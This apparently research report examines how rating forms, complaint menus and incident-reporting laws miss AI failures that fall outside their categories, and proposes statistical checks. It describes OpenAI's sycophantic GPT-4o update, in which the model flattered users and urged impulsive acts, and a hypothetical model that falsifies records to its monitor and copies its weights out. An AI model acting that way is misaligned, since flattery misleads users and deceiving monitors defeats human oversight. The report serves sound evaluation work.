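If a summary of a novel makes 20 claims and 19 are true, it scores 95%. Deleting the false claim raises the score to 100%. The score would still be 100% if the summary also left out the murder that the whole plot depends on. Raters who know the book may notice that the murder is missing, but there is no claim about it for them to mark.

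Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *FABLES*, with people who had already read the books. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Their comments showed that the summaries left out important events and characters and tended to give too much space to the end of a book, problems that the claim-by-claim scores alone would not have revealed.

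The models in that study are now old, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues later found that omissions were still common. Their method has the rater list what a correct answer needs before it checks the wrong one. The rater therefore has a place to record every omission, which may be one reason omissions ranked first in their results. Omissions might rank lower on a form that starts from what the answer contains.

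Some raters miss omissions even when they have a category for them. Hu and colleagues added steps to sound reasoning records or removed steps from them, then had language models check the records using a list that included a category for incomplete reasoning. Depending on the type of security flaw, GPT-4.1 caught 10% to 44% of these planted errors, DeepSeek-V3 caught 63% to 79%, and Mistral Large caught at least 94%. The researchers suggest that fluent text around a gap hides it from a language model, but the differences between the raters show that the extent of this effect varies by model.

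Szymanski and colleagues' results suggest one way to catch omissions. Experts wrote down much of what an answer should contain before they saw any outputs, almost as a checklist. Similarly, a reader could list a novel's ten most important events before reading a summary of it, then look for each event in the summary. The list would have gaps too, but they would depend on what the reader thought important rather than on what the model included.

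### A list that helped testers find more bugs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an older study of software testing, shows the clearest benefit from a list of categories. It introduced CheckList, a method that gives testers of language software a grid of capabilities, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, with several types of test for each.

Eighteen people with experience of language software, in three groups of six, spent two hours testing a model that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. The first group had no list, the second had short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third had those descriptions and a tool that generated many test sentences from a template. The last column shows how many bugs the testers themselves rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

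| Group | Tests written | Capabilities tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and template tool | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The list alone more than doubled the number of bugs testers reported, and the tool added little. With six people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, and testers with the list may also have counted one problem as several bugs. Still, testers without the list tested fewer than half as many capabilities, so they were very unlikely to have found the bugs in the others.

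The detailed checklists in the code review experiment made no detectable difference, but the reviewers all read the same short piece of code. The testers had to invent their own examples, so a reminder to try negation could lead them to a bug they would otherwise never have encountered. They could also test anything that wasn't on the list. A rater with a fixed set of replies is more like the code reviewers, but someone who chooses what to ask a chatbot has more to gain from a list.

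Written guidance can also help language models that act as raters. In a recent test by Chopra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored the urgency of 86 simulated disaster patients. It matched the clinicians' scores for 36% of the patients when given a simple prompt and for 78% when given written triage rules. The rules came from the same dataset as the clinicians' scores, so they suited this task well, and a general list might help less.

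## Cases from deployed systems and incident reporting

Records of a deployed chatbot's failures come from release tests, buttons under each reply, complaint menus and reports to regulators. Evidence about these forms comes mostly from single cases and from the forms' wording, not from experiments. A case can show that a form missed a failure, but not how often this happens, because undiscovered failures never become cases.

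### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
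| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Anything they noticed | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

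OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Research on related topics, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, had not yet become part of release testing.

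The user trial was unlikely to make up for the missing measure, because people often like being flattered. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The same kind of feedback therefore helped both train and judge the model. A user who is told that their café plan is wonderful may press thumbs-up, which would count in the model's favour in both training and evaluation.

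Only the expert testers had an open form, and they reported a problem. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether they noticed the flattery and considered it a matter of style, or noticed something else. If they did notice the flattery, a question about sycophancy might have helped them name it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to delay an update with good test results because a few testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. It released the update, and now calls this the wrong decision. Discounting the testers was a separate mistake from not measuring sycophancy, since OpenAI could have delayed the release without a sycophancy score or gone ahead despite a bad one.

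The decision also looks worse in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that an update is slightly off. The more often they say so about updates that turn out well, the weaker the warning was. The company could estimate how often that happens from its records of earlier releases.

After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. The new tests should help catch the same failure if it recurs. The commitment to act on qualitative evidence is more useful against failures that nobody has listed yet, provided managers follow it when a release is due.

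### Complaint menus

A thumbs-down tells a developer that a user was unhappy, but not why. Social media companies have long offered users more detailed ways to complain about posts. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, compared these tools, including the following:

| Service | What a user could report |
|---|---|
| Vine | An objection to a video, with no reason and no way to withdraw it |
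| Flickr | That a photo had the wrong rating (safe, moderate or restricted) |
| WordPress | One of four kinds of complaint, with a text box for "mature content" |
| *The Guardian* | An objection to a reader's comment, with a compulsory explanation |
| YouTube | A choice from a menu and submenu, the time in the video, and up to 500 characters of detail |

A Flickr user who thought a photo should not be on the site could only report that its rating was wrong. Crawford and Gillespie argue that even the longer menus leave little room to say how serious a problem is or to dispute the rules. They also point out that users had no way to flag something as troubling but worth keeping.

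On YouTube, the category a user chose also affected how soon someone looked at the complaint. Reports of sexual content involving minors received immediate attention, while reports of drug abuse might wait behind reports of nudity. If a chatbot company sorted complaints the same way, a user who reported dangerous medical advice as "unhelpful" might wait longer for a response, even if they explained the danger in the comment box.

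Users can also choose a label for the effect they expect it to have. Facebook once removed a picture of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. The company later restored the picture and apologised. Some of those users probably objected to the men being gay, but Facebook would have recorded their complaints as being about explicit images. Paid raters usually have less reason to misuse a label this way, because they gain nothing when an output is removed.

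These menus are now old, and Crawford and Gillespie describe what users could say but don't estimate how many complaints the menus failed to capture. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a more recent study of people who flag posts, finds that platforms still often design flags without enough thought for their users.

Better complaint menus would help only with failures that users notice and dislike. A café owner may eventually discover a wrong sum and report it, but a user who enjoys an AI's flattery has no reason to report it.

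### "Other" in records of deaths

Medical statisticians have dealt with residual categories for much longer than AI developers. In mid-nineteenth-century Paris, official figures attributed more than 10% of deaths to "other causes". An international committee later drew up a standard list of causes and spread the residual categories throughout it so that no single one looked too large. Jacques Bertillon, a French statistician, estimated that these categories together accounted for more than half of the deaths in Paris in 1900.

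Even when raters rarely choose "other", many of their answers can still be vague. In the early twentieth century, doctors in Berlin recorded 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis and 12,844 of just "bronchitis". About 88% of the cases therefore had a label that fitted but didn't specify whether the illness was acute or chronic. Labels such as "incorrect information" or "poor style" could have the same effect on a rating form.

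Removing vague labels doesn't necessarily help. American delegates wanted to drop "children's convulsions" from the list because it was poorly defined. The committee kept it, fearing that dropping it would increase the number of unknown causes and discredit the statistics. Precise labels can also make doctors appear more certain than they are.

The committee distinguished "other diseases" from "unknown or badly defined diseases". A rating form could make the same distinction by offering both "a problem that isn't on this list" and "something seems wrong, but I can't say what". The second option would have suited the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. Developers could also count how often raters chose it and compare the counts between releases.

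Star (2010) examines residual categories in both statistical systems and systems that report individual events. Recent laws on AI incidents create systems of the second kind. Death statistics have to account for every death, so a death that fits no specific cause is still counted, but an AI failure that falls outside a law's definition may go unreported.

### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Two guides from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), give much of the wording. Both laws cover four kinds of incident, one of which depends on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". An analysis of SB 53 for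 the California Legislature puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". It defines these by harm to people, rights, property or the environment, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

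Three hypothetical failures show what these definitions include:

- **Flattery:** An update makes a chatbot sycophantic. Some users make poor decisions, but nobody is injured.
- **Self-harm:** A chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, and the user dies.
- **Escape:** A model sends false records to the software that monitors it and copies its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to an outside server. The copy shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

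| Definition | Flattery | Self-harm | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: "unauthorized access to, modifications of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", leading to death or injury | No | No | Yes |
| States: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No | No | Probably not, with one death |
| States: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No | Arguable | Yes |
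| States: use of "deceptive techniques" against the developer that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No | No | Probably |
| EU: "serious incident" | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

These answers follow a plain reading of the definitions, which a court or regulator might read differently. But the GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have qualified under the state laws, even though 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

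The self-harm case is harder because the state laws would cover it only if "loss of control" includes a chatbot that gives terrible advice while otherwise working as its developer intended. A user's relatives could try to report it, since both states also accept reports from the public, but the case would still have to meet that definition.

The rules on what a report must contain are less restrictive. Morrison Foerster lists four requirements for a report in New York: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer reporting the escape could give three reasons. A form with only one label per incident would record just one of them, much as Beesetty's program reduced overlapping maths errors to a single category.

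The laws also differ in how certain a developer must be that an incident has occurred before reporting it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident or a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California gives them 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred. If a developer is still investigating whether stolen weights led to an injury, New York may therefore receive a report, while California may receive one later or never.

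New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that it included the escape of model weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Because nobody had to be hurt, the hypothetical escape could have been reportable as soon as the model copied itself. Under the current law, the copying alone would count only if it met the clause on deception, so regulators might otherwise hear about it only after the patient's death.

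### The case for a narrow duty

A narrow definition makes it easier for developers to know what they have to report and for regulators to notice when they fail to report it. If every company reports the same few kinds of event, officials can compare companies and years, and investigate each report properly. A duty to report any troubling output would produce an enormous number of reports. Companies would also disagree about what is troubling, so the company with the most reports might just be the most conscientious.

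This is a good argument for making the compulsory part of a system narrow, especially when companies face penalties for omissions. But the reports would be complete only for the listed incidents, so a year without any would not show whether sycophancy had been a problem. The definitions still require judgement, as "loss of control" shows, so companies may not report even the listed incidents consistently.

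According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports, with the information anonymised and combined. This should protect companies that report honestly, but readers may not be able to tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

Regulators can add a voluntary channel for incidents that fall outside the mandatory reporting definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reports. With both channels, officials could use the mandatory reports for comparisons and the voluntary ones to find failures that the definitions omit.

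### The OECD's reporting form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form that combines fixed answers with free text. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory:

| Compulsory field | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Free text |
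| Description | Free text |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Select-all list, with room to explain |
| Who is submitting the report | Free text and a list |
| Supporting material | Text, links or files |
| Severity | List from "hazard" to "disaster", with "other" |
| Type of harm | Eight options, including psychological harm, economic harm and "other" |

The form accepts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents that have already caused it, so someone could report the GPT-4o update before anyone was hurt. No field has a label for sycophancy, but the submitter could describe it in their own words and tick "psychological" or "economic" under type of harm.

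Some of the fixed answers are less helpful. For example, the list of ways an AI system can be related to an incident has a single option for "overreliance and intentional misuse". Submitters would tick the same box for a person who trusts a chatbot too much and for one who uses it to commit fraud. They can explain which they mean, but anyone who counts only the ticks will combine two problems that need different solutions.

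The list of AI principles, which includes fairness, safety and human autonomy, has no "other" option, although most of the form's lists do. A submitter reporting flattery may have to stretch one of these principles to cover it or leave the optional field blank.

Perset and colleagues' reporting form uses fixed answers to make reports comparable. They built it from 88 fields in four existing systems, including a portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten fields because they appeared in at least three of these systems, and added 19 to fill gaps. Drawing on existing systems keeps the form compatible with existing records, but favours information that other designers had already thought to collect. The OECD has asked national authorities to test the form, which could show whether submitters fill it in consistently and where they use "other".

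### Incidents that don't fit a database

In 2024, the AI Incident Database contained more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 reports, many of them news articles. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and they have revised their guidelines over several years to handle difficult cases as new technologies and harms appeared. This resembles the criteria drift seen among people who grade outputs, although the editors write their rules down.

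Paeth and colleagues, who help run the database, describe four recurring difficulties:

- **Unclear dates.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say when the incident began or ended, or whether each family should have a separate entry.
- **Repeated failures.** A translation system may make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people. The editors proposed recording these as "variants" of one incident.
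- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result of an election. No single viewer was clearly harmed, but the editors include such cases.
- **Missing facts.** News reports rarely explain how a system worked, and even its developer may not have kept the necessary records.

The first two difficulties affect how many incidents the database contains, and the others affect whether a case qualifies and what editors can say about it. The editors can address these problems only after someone has noticed the harm and, usually, a journalist has written about it. A fault that gets little press attention may be missing from the database, however carefully the editors design their categories.

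The database's taxonomies add further limits. One, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the technical causes of an incident. It doesn't suit a political deepfake that worked as its maker intended, because nothing failed technically. Paeth and colleagues suggest leaving such incidents out of that taxonomy, which is sensible as long as nobody treats its totals as a summary of the whole database. The database's editors had applied the taxonomy to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

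The same taxonomy handles uncertainty well. Editors mark each cause as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant passage from the news report and explain their choice. Another person can then check the label or change it when more facts emerge. A rating form could collect the same information with a question about certainty and a short text box, although raters would need more time for each error.

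### Grouping conversations without preset categories

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has tried the opposite approach of forming categories from conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which Claude first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and groups them with k-means clustering. Claude then gives each group a title and arranges the groups into broader categories.

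The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This suggests Clio can identify common topics, though artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones.

In real conversations, Clio found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that checked each conversation separately could not detect the violation. It was visible only across many accounts, just as the inconsistent translations of an app's name were visible only across a whole article.

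Clio also exposed possible gaps in Anthropic's existing filters, which look for known kinds of harmful content. The filters often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

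Tamkin and colleagues found these gaps by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5 and treating its scores as correct. Some unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and the scoring model may itself have missed some kinds of violations, so the percentages don't mean that the filters missed 40% and 69% of real violations. Across groups, the scores and the filters agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Anthropic's staff also reviewed suspicious groups before acting against accounts, so the evidence for the keyword network is stronger than the evidence for the filters' exact error rates.

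Anthropic later reported using Clio and related methods to investigate harmful uses that its standard detection had not caught. Most of these findings concern what users did with Claude, not mistakes in Claude's replies. Analysts could also use Clio to look for such mistakes, but the results would depend heavily on the first question they had it answer about each conversation. If the question was what task the user wanted help with, Clio would group the café conversation with others about business plans, regardless of the flattery. A question about how the chatbot responded to the user's ideas might produce a group of flattering replies, but an analyst would still have to think of asking it, even without a fixed list of answers.

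Clio is also poor at finding rare problems because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A single case of extreme misuse may not form a group, but one complaint or incident report could be enough to record it.

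## How to measure what a rating form misses

Completed forms don't show how many failures raters left out. To estimate that, an evaluator has to collect more data, such as ratings on a second form, comments from people who read without the list of error categories, a second rater's marks, or reports of errors whose location is already known.

### Comparing two forms

The most direct check is a split-form experiment on the evaluator's own outputs. One group of raters gets a form with a label such as "flattery", and another gets the same form without it. The evaluator then compares how often each group reports flattery, counting comments as well as ticks.

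The main cost is the number of ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between report rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each form needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

ratings. For rates of 10% and 13%, that is about 1,770. This assumes that all the ratings are independent, but one strict rater can produce 50 strict ratings. If each rater supplies m ratings, and any two ratings by the same rater have a correlation of r, the number must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 50 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45.

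| Report rates on the two forms | Ratings per form, if independent | Ratings per form, with 50 per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 | 6,100 |
| 1% and 1.3% | 19,800 | 68,300 |
| 1.2% and 3.8% | 560 | 1,940 |

The last row uses the hypothetical off-list failure from the start of this report, where adding a label raised the number of records from 12 to 38 per 100 failures. If one output in ten contains that failure, the report rate rises from 1.2% to 3.8%. Collecting enough ratings to detect a missing label with an effect this large is fairly cheap, but most budgets can't cover the ratings needed to detect small effects on rare failures.

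Having more raters each do fewer ratings also helps. With 10 ratings per rater, the multiplier falls to 1.45, so the comparison of 10% with 13% needs about 2,570 ratings per form instead of 6,100. But this requires 257 raters per form instead of 122, all of whom need training.

For comparison, Kern and colleagues collected about 9,000 ratings from roughly 180 raters on each of their five screens, and few chatbot evaluations are that large. If the correlation within raters was also 0.05, their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.5 percentage points in hate speech labels.

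Language models make this check much cheaper, because the same model can fill in both forms for every output. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable versions of the form, with the model and the items unchanged, and repeating the comparison for every model under consideration. Comparing two versions can show that the form matters but not how much results could vary, so Reiter and colleagues recommend trying more versions if the rate itself is important. Rating more outputs on one form won't reveal this variation. In their data on offensive language, differences between versions of the form and between runs made the variance of the estimate 57.7 times what sampling alone would produce. The estimate from 3,000 tweets was therefore about as precise as one from 52 tweets would be if sampling were the only source of variance.

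A split-form experiment can't show which form is more accurate. It also tests only labels that someone has thought of adding.

### Reading a sample without the list

An evaluator can look for failures that nobody has thought of by asking people to read a random sample of outputs and describe anything wrong in their own words. The evaluator then compares their remarks with the error taxonomy. Ideally, the readers have not used the form before, since a rater who has worked with ten labels for a month will probably still have them in mind.

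Suppose readers check 300 outputs and find no off-list failures. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that off-list failures affect no more than about 1% of outputs. When readers find no such failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs read, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. If they find one off-list failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

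A rate of 1% can still mean 10,000 faulty replies in a million. The calculation also assumes that readers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction, we have to divide the bound by that fraction. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review that found inspections catch 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average. At that rate, the bound for 300 clean outputs would be about 1.7%.

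Readers of chatbot replies may also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, the first readers missed both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Language models suggested other possible errors for the adjudicators to check, but they couldn't replace the first readers. The adjudicators didn't always agree, perhaps because some decisions required knowledge or evidence they lacked.

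Open reading also gives a rough idea of how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. If readers have found S kinds, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, an estimate of the total is

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If 20 kinds of failure have been found, 6 of them once and 3 of them twice, the estimated total is about 24. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how much repeated sampling from language models has not yet found. The paper warns that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the chosen sampling process could eventually find. For example, readers who enjoy being flattered could read thousands of replies without reporting flattery, so the estimate would not include it.

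### Overlap between raters

If two raters check the same outputs independently, the overlap between their findings indicates how many failures they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

Suppose rater A finds 40 errors, rater B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Rater B found half of the errors that rater A found. If rater B also found half of all the errors, there must be 60:

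estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

| | B recorded it | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded it | 20 | 20 |
| A did not | 10 | 10 (estimated) |

Together, the two raters recorded 50 different errors, so the estimate of 60 implies that both missed 10. If the outputs also contain 40 cases of flattery that the form has no way to record, the raters' counts and the overlap between them stay the same. The estimate is still 60, although the true number is 100.

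The formula works only if rater B is as likely to find the errors rater A missed as the ones rater A found. That condition fails when raters use the same closed form, because none of them can record an error the form leaves out, however many raters there are.

A milder version of this problem occurs whenever some errors are harder to find than others. If each rater has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones, then on average each rater finds 50 errors and both find the same 34. The estimate is then 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors instead of the actual 100.

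Giving the raters different forms could solve the problem. Suppose rater A keeps the closed form while rater B uses an open one and finds half of all the errors, including 20 of the 40 cases of flattery. Rater B then records 50 errors, 20 of which rater A also recorded, and the estimate is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100, which is correct. This result depends on rater B recording flattery as readily as other errors. If rater B records only a quarter of the flattery, the estimate is 80, which is still better than 60. None of the studies discussed here has tested this method on AI outputs.

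Using both people and language models as raters doesn't show what a form misses if they all fill in the same form. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in chatbots' replies. Two language models marked the same replies in the same format, partly to find errors that people had missed, and people then checked all the marks. This is a sensible way to catch overlooked errors, but everyone had to label each error as either cultural or linguistic, so there was no category for mistakes such as a wrong sum.

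The evaluator also has to decide when two marks refer to the same error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries. Their agreement (F1) was 0.20 on a strict measure and 0.34 on a looser one. If those scores applied to whole errors, the two people would share about 33 errors by the strict measure and 56 by the looser one. The same marks would then give an estimated total of about 830 errors by the strict measure and about 480 by the looser one.

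### Overlap estimates in software inspection

Software engineers have tested these estimates on documents whose defects they already knew. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight versions of requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects each. Six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had inspected each document independently. The researchers pooled the findings of every possible combination of two or more inspectors and compared the resulting estimates with the true number of defects.

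The median estimate from the formula above was 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. The jackknife, one of several formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find, was 28% too low with three inspectors. Some alternatives had less bias but occasionally gave estimates that were far off, including one that was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues conclude that no formula is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and they recommend the jackknife for four or more.

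The inspectors read the documents in their usual way, so a closed list probably had little to do with these errors. On a rating form, missing labels would add to them.

An evaluator might scale up estimates that are usually 45% too low. Briand and colleagues tried this, using the typical error on seven documents to correct the estimate for the eighth. The corrected estimates were about right on average but not for individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low usually remained far too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

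El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about teams of two. They simulated 48 situations and asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. The best formula was Chapman's, which corrects for small samples:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each inspector found, and m is the number both found. For the example of 40, 30 and 20, the formula gives 59.5. Using it led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again. This is consistent with the results from the NASA documents, because a poor estimate can still be good enough for a yes-or-no decision. The simulation also couldn't include every way real inspectors resemble one another, and in published inspection data their findings are seldom independent.

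Planting known defects may also make these estimates look better or worse than they would be in practice. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that the estimates need to be tested on defects that nobody planted before developers rely on them. They ran such a test on requirements documents from a student project. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that there was little experience of using it in real projects.

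An easier alternative is to ask raters how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found, with a median error of zero. Individual estimates could still be far too high or too low, and a rater who has never thought of flattery as a fault won't include it in the estimate.

### Planted errors

Besides showing how many errors raters catch, planted errors can help an evaluator estimate the number of real ones:

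estimated real errors = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors caught

If raters catch 30 of 40 planted errors and find 60 real ones, the estimate is 80 real errors, assuming raters catch 75% of both kinds. Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the raters in this example catch only 50% of the real errors, the true number is 120. The random words that researchers planted in translations are also much easier to find than natural errors.

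Evaluators can make planted errors more realistic by reusing real ones. In the NASA study, the experimenters reinserted mistakes that the documents' authors had made or that developers had discovered later. A chatbot developer could take failures from user complaints about earlier models and insert them into new replies.

Most importantly, some of the planted errors should be off the list, and both the listed and the off-list errors should range from obvious to subtle. For replies about the café, they might look like this:

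| | Obvious | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Listed (incorrect information) | 400 customers at £6 each bring in £24 | 400 customers at £6 each bring in £2,800 |
| Off-list (flattery) | The user is a genius and cannot fail | The budget is "impressively realistic", though it omits wages |

If raters report the obvious wrong sum but not the obvious flattery, the form is a likely cause. If they miss both subtle errors, they may need more time or knowledge. The evaluator can separate noticing from recording by giving other raters the same replies with an open form. If many of them mention the flattery while raters on the closed form record nothing, the closed-form raters probably notice it but have no label for it, although the list may also be drawing their attention elsewhere. Asking raters afterwards whether they had noticed an error is quicker but less reliable, because people may say yes to avoid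 looking careless.

The evaluator needs to plant a fair number of errors of each kind. If raters catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 90 independent attempts to catch an error, and more if the same few raters make all of them. The batch should also include replies that experts have checked and found sound, to measure false alarms. Planted errors should be rare enough that raters don't hunt for them, and the evaluator must remove them before counting real failures.

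A team can plant only the failures it has thought of, so a team that had never considered sycophancy would leave it out of both the test and the form. Open reading can supply ideas for what to plant.

### Asking openly before showing the list

An evaluator who finds a gap may also want to change the form. One option is to ask raters what is wrong with a reply before they see any labels, then show them the list of labels and let them add to their answer. The list can't influence the open answers, but it can still remind raters of failures they forgot. Comparing the two answers in every batch would also show which failures the list left out.

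The best evidence on this order of questions comes from drug trials, where researchers ask patients about side effects. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies, most of which compared open questions with checklists or rating scales. People reported more side effects when asked specific questions. Where the review could calculate a ratio, the share of people who reported at least one problem was 12% to 64% as large with open questions as with checklists.

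Six of the studies suggested that an open question brings out the more severe or bothersome problems, and that asking specific questions afterwards adds milder ones. But in two other studies, some quite severe problems emerged only in an interview. Allen and colleagues suggest that the methods may work best together, but they rate the quality of the research as low.

A smaller study by some of the same researchers shows what each step can add. Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013), in *How experiences become data*, followed patients in malaria drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania. Trial staff asked patients a general question about their health and treatments, then went through a checklist. Researchers later interviewed some of the patients who had reported more on the checklist.

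| Reports | General question | Added by checklist | Added by interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: health problems during the trial | 23 | 20 | 1 |
| South Africa: other treatments | 17 | 23 | 4 |
| Tanzania: health problems during the trial | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanzania: medical history | 285 | 245 | 15 |

Trial staff judged all the additional health problems during the trial mild and unlikely to be caused by the drug. The extra answers therefore did little to change the assessment of the drug's safety, though the trial had only 98 patients. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so we can't tell from the study what the checklist would have produced on its own, or how many of the extra answers came from being asked twice.

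Patients said they left things out of their first answers because they forgot them, thought they were unimportant, feared the consequences of reporting them, or didn't know a medicine's name. A list can help people who forget or don't know a name. It may do less for a rater who worries that reporting too many errors will look pedantic.

A second list can also add many reports if it divides the subject differently. In *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, patients answered questions about four areas of care and questions about 11 symptoms and conditions. After duplicates and unsupported reports were removed, the first set yielded 540 events and the second added another 300. A single question about a visit after discharge added 5. On a rating form, one list might cover types of mistake and another the ways a reply could harm its reader. The flattery in the café owner example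 might not fit any category in the first list but could fit "encourages a bad decision" in the second.

Even in drug research, combining general and structured questions is not standard. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers, found that 12 of 39 trials used both, 10 used only structured questions, and 7 used only general ones.

Patients and survey respondents answer from memory, while raters can reread the text. Asking an open question about every reply also takes time, and after the first few replies raters will know the list that follows the question. An evaluator could ask the open question about only a random tenth of replies, or give it to a separate group of raters.

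### Designs that still need testing

Other changes to the form have some support from related experiments, but the evidence for each has an important gap.

| Design | Closest evidence | Still untested on AI outputs with known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Open question first, then the list | Drug trials | Whether it reveals more off-list failures than a closed form |
| Item-by-item questions | Surveys and tweet labelling | Whether the extra reports are correct |
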